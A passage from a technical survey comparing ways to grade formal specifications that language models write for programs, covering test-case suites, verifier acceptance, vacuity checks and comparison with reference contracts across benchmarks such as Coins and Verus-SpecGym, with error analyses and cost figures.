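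Many proofs failed for reasons that had little to do with the contract's meaning. In one, the prover prepared steps for three goals, but Rocq had already solved two automatically, so the first step went to the wrong goal. In another, the prover tried and failed to show rule by rule that one list was a rearrangement of the other, when a single library fact would have been enough because the lists were identical. Large numbers also caused crashes, because one of Rocq's number types represents 1,000 as zero with 1,000 successor steps.

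Other failures were caused by errors in the contract. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a contract for returning the first of the longest strings in a list. It required every position where the result occurs to come no later than every position of a longest string. In ["a", "a"], the result occurs at both positions, so position 1 would have to come no later than position 0, and no proof can exist. Coins gives this contract the same verdict as a faithful one whose proof failed.

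The provers in Coins date from late 2025. In 2026, Sosso and colleagues tested coding agents that proved far more of CLEVER's equivalences than earlier models had. Those equivalences cover every input, and statements about a single case are usually easier, so a current prover would probably settle many of the cases that Gemini 3 Pro Preview could not.

### When no proof turns up

An undecided verdict has opposite effects on the two kinds of case in Coins because the prover only tries to show that a contract accepts something.

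| Case | The prover finds a proof of acceptance | The prover finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The contract passes the case, correctly | The contract fails the case, though it may accept it |
| Invalid | The contract fails the case, correctly | The contract passes the case, though it may accept it |

If the prover never succeeded, every contract would fail all its valid cases and pass all its invalid ones. For the invalid cases, Coins often doesn't attempt a proof. It first prompts the prover to judge whether a proof is possible, and if the prover answers no, the contract passes that case.

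This is a reason to be careful with the last two columns of the earlier table, which are identical in every row. 107 model-written contracts passed all the valid cases, and the prover did not show that any of them accepts an invalid case. Yang and colleagues conclude that contracts that pass all the valid cases are usually precise. They suggest this is because the varied test suite leaves little room for error and such simple programs leave little room for loose contracts.

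The first reason doesn't work for valid cases, however many there are. A valid case can only expose a contract that is too strong, and a postcondition that is always true accepts all 756. The second reason is more plausible, but Endres and colleagues found many weak postconditions for the same 164 problems, though with older models. Yang and colleagues also say that the weaker models often fail the final test because their contracts are too permissive, but by the paper's own counts, no contract that reached the invalid cases failed on them.

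Lahiri's argument gives the identical columns some support. The prover had already completed hundreds of proofs about each of these contracts, and a weak contract usually leaves less to prove. If many of the contracts had been much too weak, the prover would probably have proved that some of them accept invalid cases. But each problem had only ten invalid cases, and the prover's own judgement may have settled many of them. Testing the prover on deliberately weakened contracts would show how often it detects the weakness. Without that test, the identical columns show only that nobody proved any of the 107 contracts too weak. Stronger provers would increase the number of contracts that pass the valid cases, but they might also make the two columns differ.

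### Compiling the contract when proof fails

Agarwal and colleagues avoid drawing any conclusion from a failed proof. Their benchmark has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. An AI agent writes the precondition and postcondition in Verus, and can use the verifier while it works. (The set of tasks is called Verus-SpecBench, and Verus-SpecGym is the environment in which the agent works.)

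For each test case, the grader makes one file asserting that the contract accepts the case and another asserting that the contract rejects it. If Verus proves either assertion, that result is the verdict. If it proves neither, the grader compiles the contract into ordinary Rust code, runs it on the case and uses the output as the verdict. For the search task, the condition that no element before pos equals k becomes a loop over those positions.

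Running the code may also fail to give an answer, for example because it takes too long. The contract gets no credit for such a case, whether the case is valid or invalid. The graders discussed so far handle this situation in quite different ways.

| Grader | No verdict on a valid case | No verdict on an invalid case |
|---|---|---|
| Lahiri | Counts against the contract | Counts in its favour |
| Yang and colleagues (Coins) | Counts against the contract | Counts in its favour |
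| Ye and colleagues (VERINA) | Widens the reported range | Widens the reported range |
| Misu and colleagues (Spec-Harness) | Left out of the score | Left out of the score |
| Agarwal and colleagues (Verus-SpecGym) | Counts against the contract | Counts against the contract |

For the two strongest models on valid cases, Verus settled many of the precondition cases by proof, but a large share of the postcondition cases needed the compiled code. This fits Lahiri's experience with recursion and large ranges of values.

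Verus could already compile some contracts, but only if each quantifier ranged over a single variable with fixed bounds. Agarwal and colleagues added quantifiers over several variables, along with sets, maps and other collections. They also dropped the usual proof that the compiled code matches the contract, because that proof can fail even when the code is good enough for a test. As a result, problems such as arithmetic overflow show up as crashes when the code runs.

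### Invalid cases from contest hacks

Contest participants supplied the most useful test cases. On Codeforces, a participant can "hack" someone else's solution by submitting an input designed to break it. The website checks whether the input is legal, then runs the solution and judges its output. Agarwal and colleagues sort the results into four groups and add the official contest tests to the groups of valid cases.

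| Cases per problem, on average | Where they come from | Error they can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 80 valid inputs | Official tests and legal hacks | Precondition too strong |
| 21 invalid inputs | Hacks that the website refuses | Precondition too weak |
| 78 right outputs | Official tests and hacks that the solution survives | Postcondition too strong |
| 55 wrong outputs | Hacks that break the solution | Postcondition too weak |

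Each problem has at least five cases in every group. The website's own checker labels the outputs, so it can handle problems with several right answers, such as two-sum. Agarwal and colleagues count 489 of the 581 problems as having exactly one right output for every input. For the other 92 (16%), comparing an output with a single expected answer could mislabel a right answer.

Agarwal and colleagues also removed malformed hacks, such as one with the word "hello" where a number should be. Verus' types already exclude those inputs, so they would not help test the precondition. Some size limits probably go untested, because Codeforces cuts off very large inputs when it displays them and the researchers discarded any incomplete case.

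A contract passes only if it gives the right verdict on every case. The results show how much the invalid cases matter.

| Model | Passes all valid cases | Passes all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.3-Codex's score falls from 77% to 58% once invalid cases count. About a quarter of its contracts that pass every valid case therefore accept an invalid case or give no verdict on one. In Coins, the figure was zero out of 107. The problems and models differ, and HumanEval's tasks are simpler, but Agarwal and colleagues also use about 76 invalid cases per problem instead of ten, and their grader counts a rejection only if it can establish it. The contrast makes it more likely that Coins missed some weak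 contracts.

The sample cases given to the agents may have widened the gap between valid and invalid cases. Each agent could check its draft against three samples, all of them valid. These checks could reveal clauses that were too strong, but not clauses that were too weak.

One of the weak contracts is for the task of finding pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers in a pair are not both even. A hack with the pair (3, 6) exposed the error, since 3 divides both. In another task, the agent must choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function that compares two such ratios but never used it, so its postcondition accepted any rectangle the sticks could form.

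Preconditions often omitted a guarantee about the input as a whole. One task gives n rectangles and guarantees that some point lies in at least n − 1 of them. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that checked each rectangle's coordinates but omitted this guarantee. A hack with three separate rectangles exposed the omission. No program could satisfy a faithful postcondition on that input, because the required point doesn't exist.

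Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote a postcondition that was too strong. The task was to count the points with whole-number coordinates inside a set of circles. Gemini's contract computed the count by sorting and merging horizontal intervals, and it rejected the right answer, 13, for five identical circles of radius 2. Claude Opus 4.6 passed with a simpler contract that counted the covered points column by column.

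To find out whether more cases would change the scores, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what smaller suites would have caught. Suppose a contract gives the right verdict on P of the T cases in a group, and the grader draws k of the T at random. The chance of catching an error is:

```
1 - C(P, k) / C(T, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a contract fails one of 80 cases, a random 20 of them will catch it only 25% of the time, rising to about 95% if it fails ten. The measured scores fell sharply over the first few cases and changed little beyond about 25 to 50 per group, so most of the unfaithful contracts that the full suite caught evidently fail many cases. The calculation leaves out errors that no case in the full suite exposes.

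### Failures that do not come from a wrong contract

A contract that doesn't compile fails every test case, even if the intended specification was correct. Compilation errors caused 54 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 245 failures in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark. If all 54 contracts were otherwise faithful, fixing those errors would have raised the model's score from 58% to 67%. For the three open models, compilation errors were the most common result in several groups, so their scores are a weaker measure of how well they understood the tasks.

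The effect was larger in Coins, where a contract that didn't compile wasn't evaluated further. Yang and colleagues examined all 156 such contracts from the three best models. In 45% of them, the model had mixed up types, such as Rocq's two kinds of whole number, and in 22% it had forgotten to import a library. Another 17% contained a recursive function that Rocq rejected because it couldn't verify that the recursion would end. One of these defined a mathematically sound sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four.

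Some faithful contracts may fail because they use a construct that the compiler doesn't support. In Verus-SpecGym, a quantifier must range over machine integers or characters between stated bounds. The template places both clauses in the part of the file that Verus translates into Rust, so a contract with an unbounded quantifier probably fails even if the verifier could have handled it. The method therefore covers fewer contracts than a purely proof-based one, even though proof was supposed to help with the contracts that cannot run. For at least 86% of the problems, some model found a supported contract that passed every case. For the rest, it is unclear whether the models or the restrictions were responsible.

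Agents also had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. A model with expensive tokens or a slow connection gets fewer chances to revise its contract, and providers charge different rates for text the model has already processed. The scores therefore reflect what the models achieve under these limits, and the ranking could be different without them.

Fewer of the failures occur because the model can't solve the underlying problem. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems with unique answers for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a failing contract, and asked it to write a Python program instead. It solved 153 of them. Luck also matters a good deal. In three runs over the whole benchmark, the model scored between 56% and 58% but passed a different set of problems each time. It passed 76% of the problems at least once and only 35% in all three runs.

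## The methods compared on the same contracts

The scores in the previous sections come from different contracts, tasks and models, so they don't show which grader catches more errors. Wang and colleagues applied several graders to the same contracts. They ran 18 combinations of generation system, language model and prompt on 762 Rust tasks, which gave 13,716 files. Each file holds a program, a generated contract and the annotations that Verus needs for the proof. Verus accepted 7,134 files, and 7,081 of these contained a runnable version of the task's function.

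### Three checks on 7,081 accepted contracts

All 7,081 contracts had already passed the verifier. Wang and colleagues then checked whether each one was vacuous, ran it on test cases, and compared it with the task's reference contract using the four implications described earlier.

| Check | Contracts flagged | What a flag means |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | 104 (1.5%) | Verus proved that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true |
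| Test cases | 1,672 (23.6%) | The contract failed at least one case |
| Comparison with the reference | 3,765 (53.2%) | Verus failed to prove at least one implication |
| Any of the three | 3,790 (53.5%) | |

2,995 contracts (42.3%) passed all three checks. Another 296 were not flagged, but at least one check on each did not give a complete result. Counting them as passes would raise the share to 46.5%. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which are now old, so these rates are more useful for judging the graders than for judging current models.

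The test suites are small, averaging about 15 cases per task (six right outputs, five wrong outputs and four invalid inputs). They still flagged nearly a quarter of the contracts that Verus had accepted. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, a 2026 paper on 110 Dafny programs, also reports attempts in which the method body verified but test assertions exposed weak or missing postconditions.

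Grading a contract by whether Verus accepts its file also produces false fails. In 1,774 other files, the contract was well formed but Verus could not complete the proof. Verus still proved 14.5% of these contracts equivalent to their references, compared with 46.8% of the accepted ones. If the references are right, about 250 good contracts failed because of the program or the proof annotations that came with them.

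### Passing the tests without a proof of equivalence

Of the 7,081 accepted contracts, 4,749 passed every available test case, and Verus proved 3,000 of those (63.2%) equivalent to their references. Not all of the other 1,749 are errors that the tests missed.

| What Verus proved | Contracts that passed the tests |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 3,000 |
| At least as strong as the reference, but no proof of equivalence | 737 |
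| At least as weak as the reference, but no proof of equivalence | 373 |
| Neither relation | 639 |

The 737 contracts in the second row accept a wrong program only if the reference also accepts it. Relative to the reference, their only possible fault is being too strict.

For the remaining 1,012, Verus failed to prove that the contract is as strong as the reference. This is weak evidence of an error, because Verus may have failed to prove a true statement, the two contracts may differ only on inputs that the precondition excludes, or the reference may be wrong. Nobody has inspected all these contracts, so the number of real errors is unknown.

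The choice of proof tool probably affects the figure as well, since the prover Yang and colleagues used missed some equivalences that they later confirmed by inspection. It probably also affects the share that passed all three checks, 42.3%. Of the 3,790 flagged contracts, 55% were flagged only because of failed proofs.

### Tests and reference share a source

Of the 1,672 contracts that failed a test case, 1,666 also failed the comparison with the reference. This overlap is close to automatic, rather than independent confirmation, because a failed case is usually a counterexample to one of the four implications. For instance, if a contract rejects an input that the reference admits, the implication P0 ⇒ P is false, so no prover can prove it.

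The labels also come from the reference. Wang and colleagues used a language model and some simple rules to propose test cases. Verus then checked each proposed input against the reference precondition and each proposed wrong output against the reference postcondition. The right outputs came from running the reference program, which satisfies the reference contract.

An error in the reference therefore carries over to the tests. The faulty min_array reference described earlier accepts 1 as the minimum of [4, 6], so the test suite cannot include that output as a wrong answer. A generated contract with the same fault passes the tests and also matches the reference.

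The vacuity check, which doesn't use the reference, found some errors of this kind. Verus proved 22 of the flagged contracts equivalent to their references. In 17 of these cases, the reference was vacuous in the same way as the generated contract.

### 943 contracts altered on purpose

To measure what the tests miss, Wang and colleagues created contracts with known differences from the reference. They started with 395 contracts that had passed every test and that Verus had proved equivalent to their references, then changed one clause at a time by adding a condition, deleting one, or tightening or loosening a comparison, such as changing n ≥ 0 to n > 0.

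They kept an altered contract only if Verus still accepted the program and confirmed the direction of the change. If a clause was meant to become stronger, Verus had to prove that the new clause implies the old one, and a concrete value had to satisfy the old clause but not the new one. This left 943 altered contracts out of 3,552 attempts.

The last column of the table covers the 3,765 unaltered contracts that the comparison flagged. It gives the share for which Verus failed to prove the implication that would rule out this kind of difference.

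| Change to the contract | Caught by the tests | Same direction suspected in flagged contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | 391 of 394 (99%) | 16.2% |
| Weaker precondition | 46 of 62 (74%) | 51.1% |
| Weaker postcondition | 334 of 415 (80%) | 46.8% |
| Stronger postcondition | 0 of 72 (0%) | 54.0% |

Overall, the tests caught 771 of the 943 altered contracts (81.8%), but this average depends on the mix of changes. Stronger preconditions make up 42% of the altered contracts, and the tests caught almost all of them. Among the flagged contracts, stronger preconditions are the least often suspected problem, and the type of change that the tests never caught is the most often suspected. Weighting the four detection rates by the last column would give an average of about 55%. This figure is rough, because the column counts failed proofs and many contracts appear in it more than once.

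**Stronger preconditions** are easy to catch because every case with a legal input tests for them. This includes the wrong-output cases, which a contract passes only if it accepts the input and rejects the output. Without this rule, a contract could reject every wrong output by excluding the input. The rule also caused 355 of the stronger preconditions to fail wrong-output cases, so failing such a case doesn't prove that the postcondition is weak. A grader has to check which clause caused the failure.

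**Weaker preconditions** escape when each invalid input breaks more than one condition. One task takes a number N and an array a, with the conditions N > 0 and |a| = N, where |a| is the length of the array. Suppose the generated contract omits N > 0:

| Invalid input | N > 0 | \|a\| = N | Verdict of the contract without N > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 0, a = [5, 8] | broken | broken | Rejects, so the omission stays hidden |
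| N = 0, a = [ ] | broken | holds | Accepts, which exposes the omission |

All the invalid inputs in this task's suite also violated a remaining condition. An array cannot have a negative length, so under these two conditions only an input with N equal to zero and an empty array can reveal the omission.

**Weaker postconditions** go undetected for the same reason. A complete postcondition for the minimum of an array says that the result is an element and that no element is smaller. For [4, 6], the output 7 breaks both conditions, so a postcondition missing either one still rejects it. The output 1 breaks only the first condition, and the output 6 breaks only the second. In the experiment, the tests caught 90% of the postconditions with a loosened comparison but only 73% of those with a deleted condition. Wang and colleagues recommend that each invalid input and each wrong output break a different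 condition.

### Why no test caught a stronger postcondition

Suppose a task asks for any position of k, unlike the search task used so far, and the program happens to return the leftmost one. A contract that requires the leftmost position is too strong for this task, but Verus accepts it because the program satisfies it.

The contract also passes the tests. For arr = [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, the suite records the program's output, 1, as correct. The contract accepts 1, and it accepts the recorded output in every other valid case because those outputs also come from the program. Invalid inputs test only the precondition, and wrong outputs don't reveal that the postcondition is too strong, because a stronger postcondition rejects everything that the faithful one rejects.

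A second correct output for the same input would expose the error, because positions 2 and 3 are also correct here and the contract rejects both. Another correct program can provide such an output. For example, ordinary binary search returns 2 for this array. The Codeforces hacks that Agarwal and colleagues use can also provide one, because they record the outputs of many contestants' programs.

Wang and colleagues could also get second outputs from their own procedure, which alters right outputs to make wrong ones and discards any that the reference accepts. Keeping those as extra right outputs would fill the gap, but it would make the suite depend even more on the reference. With the faulty min_array reference, the procedure would label 1 as a right answer for [4, 6], and every contract that correctly rejects that answer would fail.

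The result of 0 out of 72 applies only to contracts that a verifier has already accepted. Many postconditions that are too strong forbid something the program does, and one right output per input is enough to catch those. Prasetya and colleagues give the example of a postcondition for the largest element of a list that also requires the result to be at least 0. The list [−5, −2, −10] exposes it, because the right answer is −2. A verifier would also reject this contract, since a correct program violates it. In the experiment, 691 of the 948 attempts to strengthen a postcondition failed verification. The program satisfies the other 72 by design, so the reference program's outputs satisfy them too, assuming that both programs give the same outputs.

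A postcondition of this kind is less harmful than the other errors. The program it certifies is still correct, but the contract would reject other correct programs, and callers could come to rely on behavior that the task doesn't require. If the task does require the stronger condition, as with min_array, the reference contract needs fixing instead.

### The chance that every case misses

For the other errors, more cases help, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how many. Suppose a contract gives the wrong verdict on a fraction p of the cases that a generator could produce. One randomly drawn case misses the error with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, the probabilities multiply:

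```
chance that n independent cases all miss the error = (1 - p)^n
```

| Share of cases that reveal the error (p) | 5 cases | 50 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% | below 0.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 61% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 74% |

So an error that shows up on 1% of cases is more likely than not to go undetected in 50 cases. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 3/p cases, which is 300 for p = 1% and 3,000 for p = 0.1%. Conversely, if a contract gives the right verdict on 300 random cases, it is unlikely to have an error that shows up on more than 1% of cases. Only cases of the relevant kind count towards n, so 300 legal inputs cannot reveal a precondition that is too weak.

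The value of p depends on the generator as much as on the contract. The "any match" contract for the original search task is wrong only when k occurs more than once. Suppose a generator fills an array with five random numbers, sorts them and picks one as k. If the numbers range from 1 to 1,000, k has a duplicate in about 0.4% of arrays, and there is about a 30% chance that none of 300 arrays has one. If they range from 1 to 5, k has a duplicate in 59% of arrays, so a handful of cases is enough if each comes with a later position of k as the wrong output.

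The formula doesn't apply to deliberately chosen cases, because they are neither random nor independent. A single array with duplicates can catch "any match", which 300 arrays of distinct values would miss. Real suites show both effects. With about five wrong outputs per task, the tests in Wang and colleagues' experiment caught 80% of the weaker postconditions. Random cases would do that only if each error were visible on roughly 28% of them, so either the alterations were crude or the cases were well chosen. But adding more invalid inputs that all break |a| = N would never have revealed the missing N > 0.

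The number of test cases needed also differs between the four kinds of error. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how many errors smaller suites would catch, and found that postconditions that reject a correct output needed the most cases. For some models, contracts with this error were still being caught at 50 to 75 cases. They suggest this is because correct outputs involve a wider variety of edge cases.

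### Rankings that change with the grader

Evaluations are usually used to compare systems, but acceptance doesn't rank them correctly because it overrates some more than others. The table below shows results on the 762 tasks for StarVerus, one of the generation systems in Wang and colleagues' study, run with five language models and worked examples in the prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

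| Model used with StarVerus | Accepted by Verus | Also pass the tests | Also proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 672 | 453 | 276 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 610 | 427 | 277 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 590 | 423 | 271 |
| GPT-4o | 558 | 385 | 242 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 487 | 343 | 231 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner has 62 more accepted contracts than DeepSeek-Chat, but the two are level on contracts that pass the tests and match the reference. The two models with the fewest accepted contracts also come last in the final column, so acceptance is somewhat informative here, but it exaggerates the differences between models.

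Comparisons between generation systems show the same problem. With GPT-4o, a system called AutoVerus got more contracts accepted than StarVerus (77.0% against 73.4%), but Verus proved the postcondition always true for 12.6% of AutoVerus' contracts and only 0.4% of StarVerus'. With Qwen3-Coder, StarVerus' acceptance rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than a third system's, VeruSAGE. Yet the shares of contracts that Verus proved equivalent differed by at most half a percentage point.

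Test scores can also mislead. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised acceptance for all five StarVerus models, along with most measures of quality. But much of the gain on test cases came from files that now passed Verus's type checks, which the grader requires before it can check their cases. On tasks where both versions of the prompt produced well-typed files, the gain was at most 9 points.

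Houdini, the older tool discussed earlier, has the highest acceptance rates but produces almost no adequate contracts. Current coding agents show the same pattern to a lesser degree. Misu and colleagues gave three agents a verifier and, in a second condition, also showed them their Spec-Harness scores as they worked. The table covers 120 FormalBench programs. "Adequate" again means at least 0.75 on both postcondition scores, here measured on test cases the agents had not seen.

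| Agent | Accepted, verifier only | Accepted, with scores | Adequate, verifier only | Adequate, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 68% | 45% | 23% | 28% |
| Codex | 74% | 69% | 25% | 41% |
| VeriAct | 87% | 68% | 25% | 28% |

The feedback lowered acceptance and raised adequacy for all three agents, although on these programs only Codex's gain in adequacy is statistically significant. Misu and colleagues attribute the drop in acceptance to the agents' limit of ten tool calls, since a stronger postcondition is harder to prove. In 37 tasks across the two benchmarks, Claude Code submitted a contract that met the target scores but failed verification.

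### Contracts for wrong programs

The comparisons so far use programs that are supposed to be correct. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, a separate group, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), asked models to write contracts for 903 faulty C programs from programming contests. The models saw the task description and the program, but weren't told that the program was wrong. Because these programs don't do what their tasks require, they must fail verification against a faithful contract.

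By that measure, GPT-5.5 was far ahead, with a well-formed contract that failed verification for 76.9% of the programs, compared with 49.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 45.1% for GPT-5.4-mini. But a contract can fail verification for many other reasons, including a proof that times out. GPT-5.5's lead almost disappeared when the researchers ran the contracts on up to 40 test cases each. They classified 26.0% of GPT-5.5's contracts as faithful, compared with 24.3% and 24.6% for the other two models.

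The test-based figures also have weaknesses. A contract that failed verification counts as faithful if it rejects more than 40% of the faulty program's wrong outputs, which is a low bar. The rule also ignores whether the contract rejects correct outputs, so a postcondition that is always false could qualify. On the other hand, the tests could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 well-formed contracts, often because the contracts were complex, and some of those may be faithful. When people classified 50 contracts per model, they agreed moderately with the tests (kappas of 0.51 to 0.57).

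The verifier accepted 185 of the models' contracts for these faulty programs. Wang, Chen and colleagues classify 74 as too weak to expose the bug and 111 as describing the faulty behaviour. The models were given the task description as well as the code, so providing both doesn't remove the risk that a model copies the bug into its contract.

Including the task description can also lower the acceptance rate of contracts for correct programs. Across three models and 500 correct programs, Frama-C, the verifier for C, accepted 22.7% of the contracts written from code alone and 18.5% of those written from code and description. One task defines a diamond of cells: order 1 is a single cell, and each further order adds all the neighbouring cells. The program computes the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the contract, and the proof was immediate.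 Given the description as well, it wrote a recursive definition in which order n adds 4(n − 1) cells to the previous order. The two definitions are equivalent, but Frama-C could not prove that they are, so the contract closer to the task's wording received a false fail.

### A language model as the judge

Asking a language model whether a contract matches the task takes less work than testing or proving it. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 527 of its own contracts, all of which compiled. It approved 49 of the 191 that had failed a test case, or about a quarter, and objected to 26 of the 336 that had passed every case. Some of those 26 objections may be correct, because the test cases could have missed real errors. The 49 approvals are more serious because each of those contracts had failed a concrete case.

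### Which method misses which error

The table assumes that the program is correct and that the test suite contains all four kinds of case, with one right output per input. The last column lists the usual reasons why a faithful contract fails.

| Method | Precondition too strong | Precondition too weak | Postcondition too strong | Postcondition too weak | Likely false fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
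| Verifier acceptance | False pass | Caught if the program needs the missing condition, otherwise false pass | Caught if the program violates it, otherwise false pass | False pass | Incomplete proof annotations, timeouts |
| Vacuity check | False pass unless it admits no input | False pass | False pass | False pass unless it admits every output | Very few |
| Test cases | Usually caught | False pass if every invalid input also breaks another condition | False pass if the program satisfies it | False pass if every wrong output also breaks another condition | Wrong labels, cases without a verdict |
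| Comparison with a reference | Caught unless the reference has the same error | Caught unless the reference has the same error | Caught unless the reference has the same error | Caught unless the reference has the same error | True implications left unproved, differences on excluded inputs, faulty references |

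## Cost and use on large codebases

Researchers report how many person-weeks, proof attempts, dollars or seconds these methods take. These units don't convert into one another, so readers can't tell from the published figures which method needs the fewest resources. The figures are easier to interpret if readers separate the resources used to build a benchmark from those used to generate and grade each additional contract.

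### Building the benchmark

Reference contracts take expert time. Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks to write and review 164 of them for Coins. CLEVER's annotators worked at a similar pace, spending about 107 hours, or nearly three working weeks, on 161 references at 40 minutes each. About half of those references had arguable errors, so a realistic time estimate should also include an audit.

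Labelled cases take less human effort if a program or website can supply the labels. Misu and colleagues collected at least 100 input-output pairs per task without manual labelling. Wang and colleagues obtained 11,641 cases automatically, but 86 of the 762 tasks still had too few of at least one kind of case. Chen and colleagues had LeetCode's judge label about 100 inputs for each of 2,494 problems, roughly 250,000 in total. They acknowledge that this makes the benchmark depend on an outside service. Nobody could repeat the labelling if LeetCode withdrew the judge.

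All three groups relied on a program, contract or judge that someone else had already written. A developer with a new task may have none of these and would then have to label the test cases by hand.

### Grading one more contract

Once the test cases exist, running a Python contract on them requires neither a prover nor a language model. Static checks need much more machine time, and the amount varies widely.

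| Grader | Work per contract | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 6 general statements and about 15 test cases | 20 seconds per proof attempt, more on retries |
| Misu and colleagues (Spec-Harness) | About 40 checks, with two proof attempts each | 300 seconds per attempt |
| Yang and colleagues (Coins) | About 766 test cases, each needing a proof or a judgement from a language model | Three attempts per proof |

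With one attempt per test case and no retries, the first grader needs at most seven minutes per contract. Spec-Harness could use almost seven hours of verifier time if every attempt reached its time limit, but most attempts on its short stubs should finish much sooner. Misu and colleagues used five inputs per task partly because ten would have taken about twice the effort.

Coins takes a lot of computation for a different reason: a language model has to write the proofs. The study took over 100,000 proof attempts, and would have taken more if the first-case stage had not removed many contracts early.

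### Generating the contract

Le-Cong and colleagues spent about $250 on closed models and used about 100 GPU hours on open ones for their FormalBench experiments. They ran at least 14 combinations of closed model and prompt on 700 programs each, so each contract cost under three cents on average. Coding agents that can revise their work cost more, up to $2.50 per problem in Verus-SpecGym.

Raising the reasoning setting of OpenAI's o3-mini from medium to high nearly doubled its cost but increased the share of contracts that verified only from 10.0% to 10.6%. The completeness rate of those contracts rose more, from 83.5% to 97.2%. Le-Cong and colleagues also tried a repair method that makes small changes to a contract and calls the verifier after each one. It raised the success rate by only half a percentage point, and they recommend saving it for last because it calls the verifier so often.

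### Contracts inside real Python projects

These costs are for short programs. Chen and colleagues also tested contracts in large codebases, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the code before and after the developers' fix, trigger tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and regression tests that pass on both. An issue has about three trigger tests and 120 regression tests on average. Another research group added some of these tests because the original suites missed some faults.

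A model reads the issue and the files that the fix changed, which come to about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) on average. It writes a precondition and a postcondition for each relevant function, along with code that attaches them. When the tests start, this code replaces each function with a wrapper that checks the precondition, calls the original function and checks the postcondition. The project's own tests supply the inputs and the program state.

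A contract passes if it accepts every test on the fixed code and rejects the trigger tests on the old code. The best pass rate was 20.2%. The table gives percentages of the 500 issues for some of the 15 models. The "loads" column comes from a separate analysis with slightly different pass rates (21.0% for Claude).

| Model | Contract loads | Accepts all correct behaviour | Rejects buggy behaviour | Passes |
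|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.0 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2 | 30.8 | 53.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 19.6 | 45.8 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5 | 77.6 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.0 | 20.2 | 30.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 12.2 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 0.8 |

On LeetCode problems, the same models did better at accepting valid cases than at rejecting invalid ones. Here the pattern is reversed, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the contracts "reject most behaviors". Their test-by-test figures don't support this conclusion for the best model, Claude, whose contracts accept 67.9% of the tests on the fixed code and reject 57.9% of the trigger tests on the old code. Contracts that don't load presumably accept nothing, so those that do load probably accept over 80% of the tests on the fixed code.

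Much of the reversal comes from the number of tests. A contract fails on correct behaviour if it raises a single false alarm in about 123 tests, but it has to reject only about three tests to succeed on buggy behaviour. For GPT-5, the gap between the two scores is 40 percentage points under this strict rule and 7 when each test is counted separately.

The issue text also helps a model reject the bug, because it often describes the faulty behaviour. Chen and colleagues print a contract for an issue in SymPy, an algebra library, where converting the equation n cos n − 3 sin n = 0 to a set of solutions raised an error. The postcondition requires a particular kind of set for that equation, but for any other equation it requires only that a successful result is a set, so it would accept the empty set as the solution of x² = 1. A contract can therefore reject the reported bug and still be much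 too weak. The tests also provide no incentive to write a meaningful precondition, since one that is always true almost never lowers a model's score.

### Does a crash count as a rejection?

Trigger tests fail on the old code with or without a contract, but the results show that a failed test alone did not count as a contract rejecting buggy behaviour. If it had, Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, would have scored above 0% on rejecting buggy behaviour even though none of its contracts loaded. A failed test was not enough for contracts that loaded either, because Claude would then have scored 82%, the share of its contracts that loaded, instead of 57.2%.

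The grader must therefore look for some sign that the contract itself rejected the behaviour. Chen and colleagues don't state whether this requires a failed assertion or whether any error raised by the contract is enough. A contract may load but crash when the function is called, for example because it uses a name it never imported. If any error is enough, such a contract rejects both buggy and correct behaviour, which would add to the pattern in the table.

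Missing imports and undefined names were Claude's largest category of failure, at 33.4%. Together with wrong function signatures, wrappers that never ran, crashed test environments and syntax errors, they made up about 65% of its failures. An agent that could run the tests and read the error messages would probably fix many of these. The rest were overly strict contracts. One required the input data to have a length, which some valid formats, such as sparse matrices, don't support. The breakdown has no category for contracts that are too weak, because it counts only errors that occurred while the tests ran.

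Better models won't remove two other obstacles. The first is that the tests check a contract only in the situations they exercise. The second is that a real function may also change objects, files or settings, and to specify such a change, the contract has to compare the state before and after the call. The sample wrapper in the prompt doesn't save a copy of the earlier state, so the model has to add code that does.

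### Specifications for an operating system kernel

Static verification can cover every state, including those that no test reaches, but few large systems are built for it. *OSVBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues) uses Hyperkernel, a small operating system kernel that comes with its own automatic verifier. The whole codebase has about 18,000 lines, and the verifier supports 49 of the kernel's 50 system calls, the operations that programs can request from it.

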